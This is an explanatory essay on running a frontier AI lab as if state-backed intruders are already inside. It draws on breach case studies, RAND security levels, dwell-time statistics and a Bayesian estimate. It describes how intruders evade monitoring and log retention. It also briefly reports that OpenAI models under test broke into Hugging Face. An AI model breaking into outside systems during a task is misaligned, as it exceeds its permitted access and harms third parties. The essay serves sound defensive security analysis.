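# Running an AI lab on the assumption that undetected intruders are already inside

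## What does it mean to assume that a breach has already happened?

"Assume breach" is the computer security rule of designing and running a system as if an attacker were already inside it. The rule grew out of dissatisfaction with the older habit of putting nearly all the effort into keeping attackers out. US government agencies, cloud companies and consultants now all recommend some version of it. Most organisations that adopt the rule plan for an intruder without believing that one is already inside, much as an engineer designs a bridge for a flood that may never come.

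A frontier AI lab, a company that trains some of the most capable AI models of the day, has reason to take the rule more literally. Foreign intelligence services want what it has, and some can spend years trying to get it. If one of them has already broken in unnoticed and will stay for months or years, only some of the standard advice still works. To see which, it helps to start with the problem its inventors were trying to solve.

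### A wall around a trusted interior

For a long time, companies protected their networks at the border. A firewall, a device that filters traffic, stood between the internet and the internal machines, and anyone who got past it could reach most of what was behind it. In *No More Chewy Centers*, a report for the research firm Forrester, Kindervag (2010) recalled the trade's motto that a network should be like an M&M, with a hard shell and a soft centre. Manufacturers built this idea into almost every security device, labelling one port "trusted" and another "untrusted".

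A border does not stop an attacker who has already crossed it. The attacker can take over one badly protected machine and use it to reach more valuable ones, which security engineers call lateral movement. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), a reference text from the US standards agency NIST, compares the arrangement to an airport. Passengers pass one checkpoint and then mix with staff and crew in the terminal, where everyone counts as safe because they came through the checkpoint. By 2020 the border had also become hard to locate, since people worked from home on their own laptops and companies kept their data on rented cloud servers.

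Kindervag's main example was a simple theft by an insider. Philip Cummings worked on the help desk of a firm that supplied software for the American credit bureaus, which gave him access to client passwords. A criminal group offered him $60 for each credit report. Cummings set up a laptop to download the reports automatically. He left the job in 2000, but the downloads continued until 2002. The group stole about 30,000 identities and caused at least $2.7 million in direct losses. Neither his employer nor the bureaus noticed. A customer, Ford Motor Credit, found the scheme while going through its bills. A stronger firewall would not have stopped the downloads, because the requests used valid passwords.

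### From slogan to standard

Doubts about the perimeter predated Kindervag's report. As Rose and colleagues recount, the US Defense Department had already worked on a design called "black core", which secured individual transactions instead of the border, and in 2004 an industry group, the Jericho Forum, publicised the case against trusting a machine because of its location on the network. Kindervag supplied the name "zero trust" and the rule that no network is trusted, inside or outside. Security staff, in Kindervag's words, "must stop trusting packets as if they were people" (packets are the small units in which data travels). In practice this meant securing access to every resource wherever the request comes from, giving each user the least access the job needs, and inspecting and logging both internal and external traffic. Limiting each user's access shrinks what engineers call the blast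 radius, which is how much an intruder can reach from one compromised account, machine or person.

Three months later, the idea gained a more powerful backer in Debora Plunkett, who ran the National Security Agency (NSA) directorate that protects the US government's most sensitive networks. She spoke at a security forum on 16 December 2010, according to eWeek. "The most sophisticated adversaries are going to go unnoticed on our networks," Fox News quoted her as saying. She also said her agency had to assume that no component of its systems was safe. Kindervag had also written of patient, "low and slow" intruders, but he relied on inspection to expose them, while Plunkett expected the best of them to escape it. Mike McConnell, a former head of the NSA, went further at the same forum and said that an outside inspection had found no major computer system free of intruders. Outsiders can't check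 that claim, and McConnell by then ran the intelligence business of a consultancy.

The forum took place while WikiLeaks was publishing about 250,000 American diplomatic cables. Rash (2010), in *Taking Heed to NSA's Assumption on Security Breaches Is Sound First Step*, used the leak to explain what Plunkett's advice would change. Anyone with access to the network could read the whole store of cables, so Chelsea Manning, an Army private at a base in Iraq, could read messages about Russia. Monitoring would probably not have caught the copying, because Manning was an authorised user, but dividing the store would have limited the loss to one part of it.

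Microsoft built drills around this assumption. Its *Red Teaming* (2014) announced a white paper on the company's "Assume Breach" strategy, in which a full-time "red team" of employees attacks the company's own cloud and a "blue team" of defenders tries to find them. Microsoft says that the red team works against live systems without warning, so the defenders cannot tell an exercise from a real attack, and that the two teams disclose everything to each other afterwards. The drills let the company measure how quickly it noticed a break-in and how well it recovered, which it could not learn from a record of blocked attacks.

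NIST's text of 2020 gave the doctrine a definition and a mechanism. Zero trust, for Rose and colleagues, is a set of ideas for making accurate decisions about access "in the face of a network viewed as compromised". Each request goes to a decision point, which weighs how sure it can be of the user's identity, whether the device is in good condition, and whether the time, place and behaviour look normal. An enforcement point then opens or refuses the connection. In the airport, this would mean moving the checkpoint from the terminal entrance towards each gate. Seven tenets fill in the rest:

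- treat every data source and computing service as a resource to protect;
- secure all communication, wherever on the network it runs;
- grant access one session at a time;
- let access policy depend on the current state of the user, the device and the request;
- monitor the condition of every machine;
- authenticate and authorise before access, and keep doing so;
- collect as much information as possible and use it to improve security.

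In 2021, a presidential order required US federal agencies to adopt zero trust. The current guidance on adopting it is NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026), published in January with detailed manuals. In May, NSA (2026) put them all on one website. The primer sorts the Defense Department's 152 zero-trust activities into five phases, and the manuals so far cover 91 of those activities. The primer's audience includes private industry, but the guidelines are not mandatory, so an AI lab can choose whether to follow them.

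### The ordinary form and the strong form

Taken literally, these documents already set a demanding standard. The NSA primer defines "assume breach" as operating as though an adversary is in the environment now. Rose and colleagues write that machines should always act as if an attacker were on the network. The measures that follow are milder than this wording: checking every connection, encrypting traffic, denying access by default, logging and monitoring. They limit how far an intruder can get. None of the seven tenets covers what people write down, where they discuss it, or what they decide to work on.

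Assuming that a breach has already happened can mean two things. In the ordinary sense, designers should build the system so that a breach does limited harm. In the strong sense, everybody in the building should act as if an unseen intruder is present today and reads what staff read.

A planning document on a lab's shared drive might describe the next large training run, a new method that greatly improved small test models, and the week when the security team will replace its monitoring software. Under the ordinary form of the assumption, the lab restricts the file to the eleven people who need it, encrypts it, logs each opening, and sets an alarm for bulk downloads or unfamiliar devices. If an intruder takes over a laptop in the marketing department, the plan stays safe. The eleven people keep writing to one another as before.

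Under the strong form of the assumption, an intruder controls one of the eleven accounts. The file is opened at a normal hour on the usual laptop, and the log shows an authorized colleague reading it. Tighter permissions do not help much here, so the lab has to ask whether the document should exist in this form. Staff might leave out the detail that makes the method work and explain it in a room without devices. They would remove the date of the software change from the drive, because an intruder who knew it would know when to lie low. If they wrote the method down last month, they would now plan as if a rival has it. But with these precautions, a new employee can no longer find the plan by searching for it, and a colleague who might have spotted an error in the method never sees it.

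Some practices that are good under the ordinary form of the assumption become awkward if an undetected intruder is already inside. After each exercise, Microsoft's two teams list the gaps in the company's defences and share them, but such a list on an internal server would be among the most useful things an intruder could find there. Quiet logs are also much less reassuring, since a network with a well-hidden intruder can produce them just as a clean one can. Rose and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, counting stolen credentials, subversion of the decision point, and the store of network information among the threats to a zero-trust system.

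The strong form of the assumption is useful only if it has a limit, though. An intruder who controlled every machine would control the encryption, the logs and the tools for hunting intruders, so no precaution that runs on a computer would be worth taking. Plunkett's advice to treat every component as unsafe comes close to assuming such an intruder. A usable assumption has to specify what the intruder controls. One reasonable choice is several ordinary staff accounts, the laptops that go with them and everything those people can open, but not yet the best-guarded machines.

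### What a lab has to lose

The model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, are ideally kept on those best-guarded machines. The American research organisation RAND called them the "crown jewels" in its report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), because they contain the result of all the money, data and research that went into training. It cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of a word). A thief who has the weights needs only the computers to run them and a description of the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal.

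The second asset is know-how. RAND's sequel, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), defines algorithmic insights as techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve AI systems. These include ways of designing and training a model, improving it after the main training, and running it more cheaply. Such insights are very valuable. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance.

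Third, a lab can lose the integrity of its models, even if an attacker takes nothing. *AI Integrity*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, defines integrity as freedom from secret or unauthorised modifications that could compromise how a system behaves, and argues that it gets too little attention compared with secrecy. The distinction can affect which building rules a lab follows. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), these rules come from US government standards for rooms that hold secret intelligence, and the choice between them depends on whether a lab worries only about theft of weights and cryptographic keys or also about sabotage and stolen algorithms.

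Model weights are easier to protect from theft than research insights. RAND estimated in 2024 that the weights of a frontier model took up terabytes, and expected them to grow. A thief has to move all of that data out, so a defender can limit how much data can leave and monitor what does. The lab can also keep the weights on a few machines, because most people who use a model never need to read them. An insight may fit in a few sentences. It exists in code, chat messages, slides and several people's heads at once, and many engineers need it to do their jobs. Experts at a workshop run by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that even an idea as important as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

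Stolen weights and stolen insights also differ in their value to the thief. Stolen weights work at once, but they are a single model, which newer models overtake. A stolen insight doesn't come with a working model, and it is of little direct use without the computers, data and engineers to apply it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who had obtained the core techniques before their publication could have improved every large language model they trained from then on. For a state with a capable AI industry of its own, such an insight may well be more valuable than the weights. It is also easier to steal for the intruder described above, who has a researcher's account and only has to read.

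### How strong an intruder to assume

RAND's 2024 report sorted attacks into five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and matched each with a security level, SL1 to SL5. The last column follows the one-line summaries of the five levels in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025).

| Capacity | People and time | Budget | Starting position | Matching security level |
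|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | SL1: likely stops amateur attempts |
| OC2, professional opportunist | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Own hacking infrastructure, no access | SL2: likely stops most opportunistic professional efforts |
| OC3, crime syndicate or insider | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with far fewer resources | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; an insider has real access | SL3: likely stops syndicates or insiders |
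| OC4, standard state operation | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications | SL4: likely stops most standard operations by leading institutions |
| OC5, top-priority state operation | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades | SL5: could plausibly claim to stop most top-priority operations |

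Each capacity includes those below it, so a state operation can also recruit an insider. The levels in the table concern weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add a parallel scale for insights, and a lab may reasonably aim for different levels on the two scales.

The intruder assumed in the strong form belongs in the last two rows of the table. OC4 operations are less rare than their budget suggests, since RAND estimates that the top cyber nations can each run more than 100 a year, while OC5 covers only the handful they care about most. The promised protection also weakens towards the bottom of the table, from "likely" to "could plausibly claim", and from SL4 upwards it covers only "most" operations, considered individually. A hypothetical lab that stops nine in ten operations and faces five independent ones has a 41 per cent chance (1 − 0.9⁵) that at least one gets through.

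All of this rests on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people, including government security staff and employees of AI companies, and had them estimate how feasible each of 38 attack methods was for each class of attacker. They agreed fairly well about OC1 to OC3 but much less about OC4 and OC5, where many of the operations that would settle the matter have never become public.

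## How long have intruders stayed hidden in well-defended organisations?

State-backed intruders have stayed unnoticed inside large technology companies for anything from a few weeks to several years. Company statements, investigators' reports and one government inquiry describe a handful of the intrusions that have been discovered in enough detail to compare how the intruders got in, how long they stayed, what they took and who noticed. Like an AI lab, the victims employ skilled engineers, run their own security teams, and hold designs or code that a foreign government would like to read.

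The longest recorded intrusions lasted longer than any of these. In 2012 the Wall Street Journal reported that intruders had used executives' stolen passwords to read files at Nortel, a Canadian maker of telephone equipment, for about a decade. In 2024 US agencies said that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese group, had kept access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years. The shorter cases are more useful here because their investigators explained more of what happened.

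### Chip designs from NXP

NXP is a Dutch company that designs chips for cars, access cards and phone payments. A Chinese group known as Chimera had access to its network from October 2017 until early 2020, according to Techzine's *What made NXP so valuable to Chinese hackers?*, which summarises an investigation by the newspaper NRC. The group logged in with employees' details that had leaked from sites such as LinkedIn and Facebook, and got past two-step verification by changing the phone numbers. The intruders came back every few weeks to search for chip designs and read staff email, and they sent out what they wanted through OneDrive and Dropbox, storage services in everyday office use.

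NXP learned of the intrusion because the same group, Chimera, had also broken into the airline Transavia. Van Gerven's *Chinese hackers siphoned data from NXP’s network for two years* reports that the security firm Fox-IT was investigating at Transavia when it noticed connections coming from NXP's internet addresses. If Chimera had left the airline alone, it might have stayed in NXP's network much longer. Fox-IT's parent company, NCC Group, handled a series of break-ins at other victims in the high-tech and aviation industries, where the longest stays lasted three years, according to SC Media's *Hackers hijacked cloud accounts of high-tech and aviation firms*.

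The public learned of the NXP breach only in November 2023, although the company had mentioned it in several annual reports and said it expected no material effect on its business. NXP admits that the intruders took intellectual property, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Dutch chipmaker NXP* (2023) lists proprietary chip designs among the losses, but nobody outside the company knows which designs. NXP's reassurance is hard to test. A design stolen in 2018 might appear in a competitor's product years later, or it might help the competitor's engineers without appearing in any product.

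### A signing key at Microsoft

In spring 2023, a group linked to the Chinese government, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, read the email of the US Commerce Secretary, the American ambassador in Beijing and people at 22 organisations. It downloaded about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. The fullest account is *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and private experts.

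When a user logs in, Microsoft's system issues a token, a digital pass signed with a secret key. Storm-0558 had one of these keys and used it to forge tokens, so it did not need anyone's password. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and had meant to retire it in March 2021, but never did. Because of a flaw in the software that checked tokens, those signed with the consumer key also worked for business and government mailboxes. Together, the key and the flaw gave the group access to essentially any Microsoft-hosted mailbox in the world.

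The State Department, a Microsoft customer, discovered the intrusion. Its analysts had written their own alert, called "Big Yellow Taxi", to flag any program that opened mailboxes in an unusual way. The alert went off in mid-June 2023. It had raised false alarms before, and the activity could have been normal, but the analysts followed it up and called Microsoft. By then the group had been in some mailboxes for about a month, counting from the earliest access Microsoft could trace.

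The alert relied on a log that Microsoft supplied only with a premium licence, which few if any of the other victims had bought. A week later, Microsoft told the Commerce Department that the department was also a victim. The department could not check what the intruders had already done in its mailboxes, because Microsoft had not collected those records for customers on the cheaper licence. British investigators lacked the same records.

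The group had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks, including the days it took Microsoft to shut it out. It may have held the key for much longer. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about the theft, including a corrupt insider and a quantum computer able to break the encryption. In September 2023 it said the most probable explanation was that the key had ended up in a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory that Windows saves when the system fails, and that the group had found the file during an earlier break-in. Microsoft soon realised it had no evidence of such a file, told the Board so in November, and corrected its public statement in March 2024. When the Board finished its review that month, Microsoft still did not know how or when it had lost the key, or whether it had lost others.

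The earlier break-in did happen, and it came through an acquisition. Microsoft believes that Storm-0558 had compromised the device of an engineer at Affirmed Networks, a 5G company. Microsoft bought the company in 2020, gave the engineer a corporate login, and let the device connect to its network. Between April and August 2021, the group used a copied token to pass as that employee and looked in particular for documents about how Microsoft manages identities and logins. Microsoft suspects that the group obtained the key during this intrusion, mainly because it is the only other intrusion by the group that Microsoft knows of, but it has no direct evidence. If the suspicion is right, the group held the key for about two years before anyone noticed.

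Google told the Board that it could tie Storm-0558 to Operation Aurora, a series of break-ins in 2009 at Google and more than two dozen other companies. The Aurora intruders wanted the source code for account logins, the names of the engineers who wrote it, and the places where companies kept the keys for login cookies. The group was apparently still seeking this kind of access fourteen years later, so an organisation that ends one break-in may still be a target for the same intruders.

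### Email as a way further in

The Russian group Midnight Blizzard, also called Nobelium, got into Microsoft a few months after the State Department's discovery, with far less effort. The group had run the 2020 SolarWinds campaign, which hid malicious code in an update to widely used network software. According to The Stack, it took some of Microsoft's source code for managing cloud logins during that campaign. In late November 2023, the group tried likely passwords on many accounts until one worked. It was an old Microsoft test account whose permissions gave access to company email. Microsoft found the intruders six or seven weeks later, on 12 January 2024, and reported that they had read emails belonging to senior leaders and to cybersecurity and legal staff (Microsoft, 2024).

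The intruders first looked for what Microsoft knew about Midnight Blizzard, their own group. This is probably the most useful detail in the case for a lab that suspects an intruder. It is direct evidence that a hidden intruder will read the security team's mail to find out how much the defenders know, and it makes precautions such as keeping the date of a monitoring change off the shared drive seem more reasonable.

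Seven weeks is a short stay for a state-backed group, and Microsoft's own staff discovered the intrusion, but the damage continued afterwards. In January Microsoft had no evidence that the group had reached any source code. Two months later, an update from Microsoft (2024) reported that the group was using passwords and other secrets from the stolen email to break in again, and had got into some of the company's code repositories and internal systems. Customers had sent Microsoft some of those secrets. The group had also increased its password guessing as much as tenfold in February.

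### Machines without monitoring

Most large companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on every laptop and server. It records what runs there and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. Firewalls, remote-access gateways and other sealed appliances usually can't run EDR. A suspected Chinese group exploited this with BRICKSTORM, a backdoor (a hidden program that lets an intruder return) built to run on such appliances.

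*Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes intrusions that Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, investigated from March 2025 onwards at American law firms, software providers, outsourcing companies and technology businesses. The intruders had gone undetected for 393 days on average. In many cases Mandiant could not establish how the intruders had got in, because the victim had already deleted the logs from that time. In at least one case the intruders used a flaw that the product's manufacturer did not yet know about.

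The group moved from the appliance to other systems using valid passwords, which its malware had probably captured on the appliance. It most often targeted the software that manages a company's virtual machines, the simulated computers that share one physical server. In at least two cases it copied whole virtual machines that held passwords and login data, then took files from the copies without switching them on, so the security software installed on them never ran. In several cases it logged in to the victim's internal code store through the ordinary web page and downloaded entire repositories. It also read the email of key individuals, including developers and system administrators in some cases.

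The group watched its victims and reacted to what they did. At one company, it planted a new copy of the backdoor after the investigation had begun and set it to stay inactive until a date months later. At several others, it had removed the backdoor before anyone looked for it, and investigators found it only in old backups. Yoder and colleagues never saw the group use the same malware sample or control domain at two victims, so a list of those found at one company would not have exposed the group at another.

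F5, a Seattle company, makes this kind of appliance. Its BIG-IP products direct and filter network traffic for 85 per cent of the Fortune 500. In October 2025 it disclosed that state-backed intruders had gained long-term access to its systems. Insurance Journal (2025) carried a Bloomberg report based on accounts from unnamed people whom F5 had briefed or who knew the case. They said the intruders entered in late 2023 through F5's own software, which its staff had left exposed to the internet against the advice F5 gives its customers. The intruders then moved to the machines that ran the company's virtual servers and did almost nothing for more than a year. F5 discovered them on 9 August 2025, after about 20 months. The sources identified the malware as BRICKSTORM and blamed China. A Chinese official called the accusation groundless.

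The intruders took part of the BIG-IP source code and details of vulnerabilities that F5 had not yet made public. F5's *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* (2025) concedes that the company's controls were "uneven". It reports no evidence that anyone altered the source code, and two outside security firms checked and agreed. This finding is more reassuring than any statement about what the intruders read. Engineers can check source code, or a lab's research notes, for changes by comparing them with older copies, but reading a file leaves a trace only in a log, if it leaves one at all.

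### How they avoided notice

| Intrusion | Way in | Time undetected | Taken | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NXP, 2017–2020 | Leaked employee passwords | A little over two years | Chip designs, email | Investigators at another victim |
| Storm-0558 at Microsoft, 2023 | Signing key, stolen by unknown means | About a month, after a theft that may date from 2021 | Email from 22 organisations | A customer, the State Department |
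| Midnight Blizzard at Microsoft, 2023–2024 | Guessed password on an old test account | Six or seven weeks | Email, and through it some source code | Microsoft's security team |
| BRICKSTORM victims, found from 2025 | Often unknown; network appliances where evidence survives | 393 days on average | Email, code repositories, stored passwords | Varied; some victims by scanning backups |
| F5, 2023–2025 | Its own exposed software | About 20 months | Source code, details of unfixed flaws | F5, by means it has not described in its published lessons |

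In most of these cases the intruders held a credential that the system accepted as genuine. They logged in to NXP with a correct password and gained access to Microsoft's mail servers with a properly signed token. An intruder in one of a lab's eleven authorised accounts would also have valid credentials. Defenders can then detect the intruder only by behaviour. The State Department caught Storm-0558 because its alert was based on which program was opening the mailbox rather than on whether the request had valid credentials.

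The intruders also preferred tools that the victim already had, which engineers call living off the land. For example, Chimera used OneDrive, and the BRICKSTORM group visited the code store's web page. ITPro reports that the Chinese group Salt Typhoon worked this way in its attacks on US National Guard networks and congressional email. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that some groups now collect passwords with the traffic-recording function built into network devices. These groups may never need to touch a monitored laptop. A defender who searches for unfamiliar programs will find little, because the evidence is normal programs being used at the wrong time or by the wrong person.

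Intruders usually got in through something that nobody was looking after. Besides the appliances, these entry points included a forgotten test account at Microsoft and a laptop that came with an acquisition. Yoder and colleagues advise companies to start any search for intruders by listing such equipment, including conference systems, door-badge systems and devices that should have been switched off years ago.

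These organisations may not have been well defended. The Cyber Safety Review Board called the 2023 intrusion preventable, judged Microsoft's security culture inadequate, and noted that other cloud companies had controls that Microsoft lacked. F5, if its briefings are right, ignored its own manual. Doing the basics properly would protect a lab from such trouble up to a point. For example, retiring Microsoft's 2016 key on schedule would have made the forged passes useless.

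But doing the basics everywhere for years is difficult, even for companies like Microsoft and F5, which sell security products and know the rules as well as anyone. A patient intruder needs only one neglected device among many thousands. Prompt repairs would not close every gap either, because the first attack on a flaw comes, on average, seven days before the fix is released, according to Kutscher. We can also learn little from these cases about the best attackers. A competent amateur could guess the password of a test account, and a state with OC5 resources, the top of RAND's scale, can do much more when it has to.

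Investigators need logs to explain a long intrusion, and many organisations delete theirs after 90 days. If an intruder is discovered after 393 days, the logs for more than three-quarters of the stay are already gone, including those from the day of entry. Longer storage helps, and Mandiant recommends keeping the administrative logs of network devices for at least a year. But one of the people who described the F5 breach said that intruders go quiet for a year because many companies keep their logs for about that long. Some groups also wipe the logs on the machines they control. A company that cannot establish what an intruder read may have to assume that it was everything within reach.

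### What the averages leave out

The standard measure of how long intruders stay hidden is dwell time, the period between an intruder's first entry and its discovery. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives the newest figures, from more than 500,000 hours of investigations during 2025. The median dwell time worldwide was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who get hired as remote staff under false identities.

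The 14-day figure is nearly useless to an organisation worried about spies, because it covers every sort of break-in. Of the groups that Mandiant observed in 2025, 41 per cent were criminals after money and 16 per cent were engaged in espionage. Many of the criminals use ransomware, which locks up a victim's data until the victim pays. A ransomware gang has to announce itself to collect its money, and in 44 per cent of ransomware cases the victim first heard of the break-in from the attackers. In those cases the gang chose when the victim found out, so the time before discovery is a poor measure of the victim's ability to find someone who wants to stay hidden.

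The overall median of 14 days also obscures how long spies stay. A median is the middle value when all cases are ordered by length, so it does not show how much longer than 14 days the longer intrusions lasted. If every intrusion of more than 14 days in Mandiant's files had gone on for ten years, the median would still be 14 days. The espionage figure of 122 days is also a median, so about half of the detected spies had stayed for longer than four months. BRICKSTORM's 393 days is a mean, which a few very long stays can raise, so it is not directly comparable with the 122 days.

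Victims are getting better at detecting break-ins themselves. In 52 per cent of Mandiant's 2025 investigations the organisation found the first evidence internally, up from 43 per cent in 2024. Outsiders such as police forces, security firms or customers told 34 per cent of victims, and the attackers told the remaining 14 per cent, for instance through a ransom note. Spies have no reason to tell their victims, so a company with a spy in its network has to rely on its own staff or, as NXP did, on an outside tip.

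No dwell-time figure includes the intrusions that nobody has found. If spies enter twenty companies, and ten discover them after four months while the other ten never do, a survey of the discovered cases will report a median of four months. It would report the same median if there were ten thousand undiscovered cases. The average stay can also rise when security improves, because defenders who learn to spot a kind of intruder they used to miss will uncover old cases. Mandiant links the rise from 11 to 14 days to the number of espionage and North Korean cases it handled, which could mean that spies have become more active or that companies have become better at finding them.

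The BRICKSTORM campaign suggests that many intrusions can go undiscovered. When Mandiant published its findings in September 2025, it also released a free tool for finding the backdoor. CyberScoop reported that Charles Carmakal, Mandiant's chief technology officer, told reporters that many organisations would use the tool and find that the group was in their networks or had been there in the past. Mandiant sells this kind of investigation, so it had a commercial interest in the forecast, but its staff had also just spent months finding intruders who had gone unnoticed for a year.

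Even for intrusions that were discovered, the public record is incomplete. Investigators date an entry from the earliest surviving trace, so the intruder may have stayed longer than the published figure. Microsoft put the start of the mailbox break-ins at 15 May 2023, but the Board heard that they may have begun earlier, because the usual logs went back only 30 days. Many victims also don't disclose intrusions. According to the Board's review, Operation Aurora hit two dozen or more companies, and only Google both confirmed that it was a victim and publicly blamed China.

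A lab should therefore plan for intruders to stay hidden for a year or more, rather than a fortnight. Even this estimate is based on intruders who were found because they made a mistake or because their victims had the right log switched on.

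## How likely is it that an AI lab is already penetrated?

Nobody outside the labs can say whether a foreign intelligence service has an intruder in one of their networks, and the labs may not know either, so any estimate has to start from indirect evidence. Some break-ins at AI companies have become public, and several outsiders have judged how well the labs defend themselves. No lab has publicly reported finding a state-backed spy in its systems, but that is weak evidence that there are none if the labs would probably miss one.

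### Break-ins on the public record

The best-known case dates from early 2023, when somebody got into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work. The intruder copied details of the company's designs from forum posts but did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023, and the public found out fifteen months later from a New York Times report, which *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) summarises. According to Digital Trends, OpenAI believed the intruder was a private individual without foreign ties, and it did not tell the FBI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an employee, had warned that Chinese intelligence might be able to get into the company's systems. OpenAI later dismissed him, for reasons it says had nothing to do with the warning.

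Woollacott's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* reports that training data, algorithms, results and customer data apparently stayed safe. This is less comforting than it sounds, because if an algorithmic insight can fit in a few sentences, it will turn up in a forum where researchers discuss their work, and "details about the design" are hard to separate from "algorithms".

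Anthropic had several security lapses in spring 2026. In March, a badly configured website system revealed that it had an unreleased model, Mythos Preview, and the company accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. In April, a group of outsiders used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic opened it to a few selected organisations. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, lists all three lapses and ranks the April breach as the most serious. Anthropic said that none of its own systems were affected, according to daily.dev's *Unauthorized users reportedly gain access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model*. The group could query the model, but this is very different from having its weights, because Anthropic could cut off access once it knew.

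In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An intruder at an AI company may therefore now be another company's AI model.

The closest case to the intruder assumed here was a break-in by friendly researchers. On 23 July 2026, three researchers from a small security firm, Hacktron AI, began probing OpenAI with the help of Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model. They combined a flaw in the software behind OpenAI's public help forum with a flaw in its sign-on system, and took over accounts belonging to OpenAI employees, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026). One account was connected to the private store that holds the core source code for OpenAI's AI systems. The researchers used it to propose a harmless change there, stopped without reading the code, and told the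 company, which paid them $6,500. *Indian Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude To Breach OpenAI Systems* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that they had spent less than $3,000 on AI.

That bill fits easily within the $10,000 that RAND allows its "professional opportunist", the second-weakest of its five attackers, although the time of three skilled people would have cost more. They got an ordinary employee's account and whatever it opens, which is what the strong form of the assumption supposes an intruder has. Hacktron says the access could have extended to staff chat and email. A spy in the same position would have kept the access secret and continued reading.

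These cases show that intruders can compromise a forum, a contractor or a staff account without breaching the best-guarded machines. None of them shows that anyone took a frontier model's weights or that a state was responsible.

### How good are the defences?

Labs do not publish their security levels, so most estimates come from outsiders. In *Security*, a May 2025 conference talk, Thiergart offered a personal guess that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving to a solid SL3, while a few might have started on SL4 and some were much further behind. Thiergart co-leads a group of about 40 people from across the industry who work on SL5. At the time, researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops.

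About a year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the labs at roughly SL3, with some measures that belong to SL4. Anthropic, for instance, lets only approved programs run on certain machines. It also limits how much data can leave its network, although it enforces that limit in the network and SL4 requires enforcement in hardware.

The Financial Times published the newest estimate in December 2026. Security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3 (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). The rating came from two unnamed people familiar with the matter (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, said on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

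The agreement between the three estimates is weaker evidence than it seems if they all reflect the same opinion from a small circle of specialists. The estimates also can't show whether the labs' security stayed the same between 2025 and 2026 or improved within a broad category. An admission from Anthropic is probably better evidence than any of them, because a company has little reason to call its own security insufficient unless it is. Mehta reports that Anthropic conceded in its August 2026 risk report that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and state-backed hackers using advanced techniques.

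SL3 gives no assurance against standard state operations, and RAND estimates that each leading cyber power can run more than a hundred of these a year. Labs also usually protect staff email and chat less strictly than model weights, so an intruder who only wants to read messages has an easier job than you would expect from the rating.

These figures allow a rough starting probability. Suppose one state directs two of its hundred yearly operations at a particular lab, and each has a one-in-six chance of getting in and staying undetected. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (5/6)², or about 30 per cent. With five operations it would be about 60 per cent. Nobody outside an intelligence service knows either input, so the 30 per cent is only an illustration, but it is hard to find inputs that fit RAND's account and give a figure close to zero.

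### What a quiet year is worth

Now suppose that a year passes and the security team finds nobody. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new probability that an intruder is present:

P(intruder, given a quiet year) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Here p is the probability, before the year began, that an intruder was present, and d is the probability that the team catches an intruder within a year if there is one. The numerator is the probability that an intruder is present and the team misses them. The denominator adds the probability that the network is clean, which always produces a quiet year if we ignore false alarms.

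If 300 of 1,000 labs have an intruder (p = 30 per cent) and each security team has a 50 per cent chance of catching its intruder, 150 labs find theirs and 150 do not. Including the 700 clean labs, 850 labs have had a year without alarms, and 150 of them, or 18 per cent, still have an intruder. If the chance of catching an intruder is only 10 per cent, 30 labs find theirs and 270 do not. Then 970 labs have had a year without alarms, and 28 per cent of them have an intruder, so the lack of alarms is almost no evidence that a lab is clean.

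Each further year without a detection lowers the probability that an intruder is inside, but only slowly if the detector is poor. The figures below start from a 30 per cent probability and assume that nobody new gets in.

| Chance of catching an intruder in a year | After one quiet year | After three | After ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 25% | 24% | 15% | 2% |
| 10% | 28% | 24% | 13% |
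| 2% | 30% | 29% | 26% |

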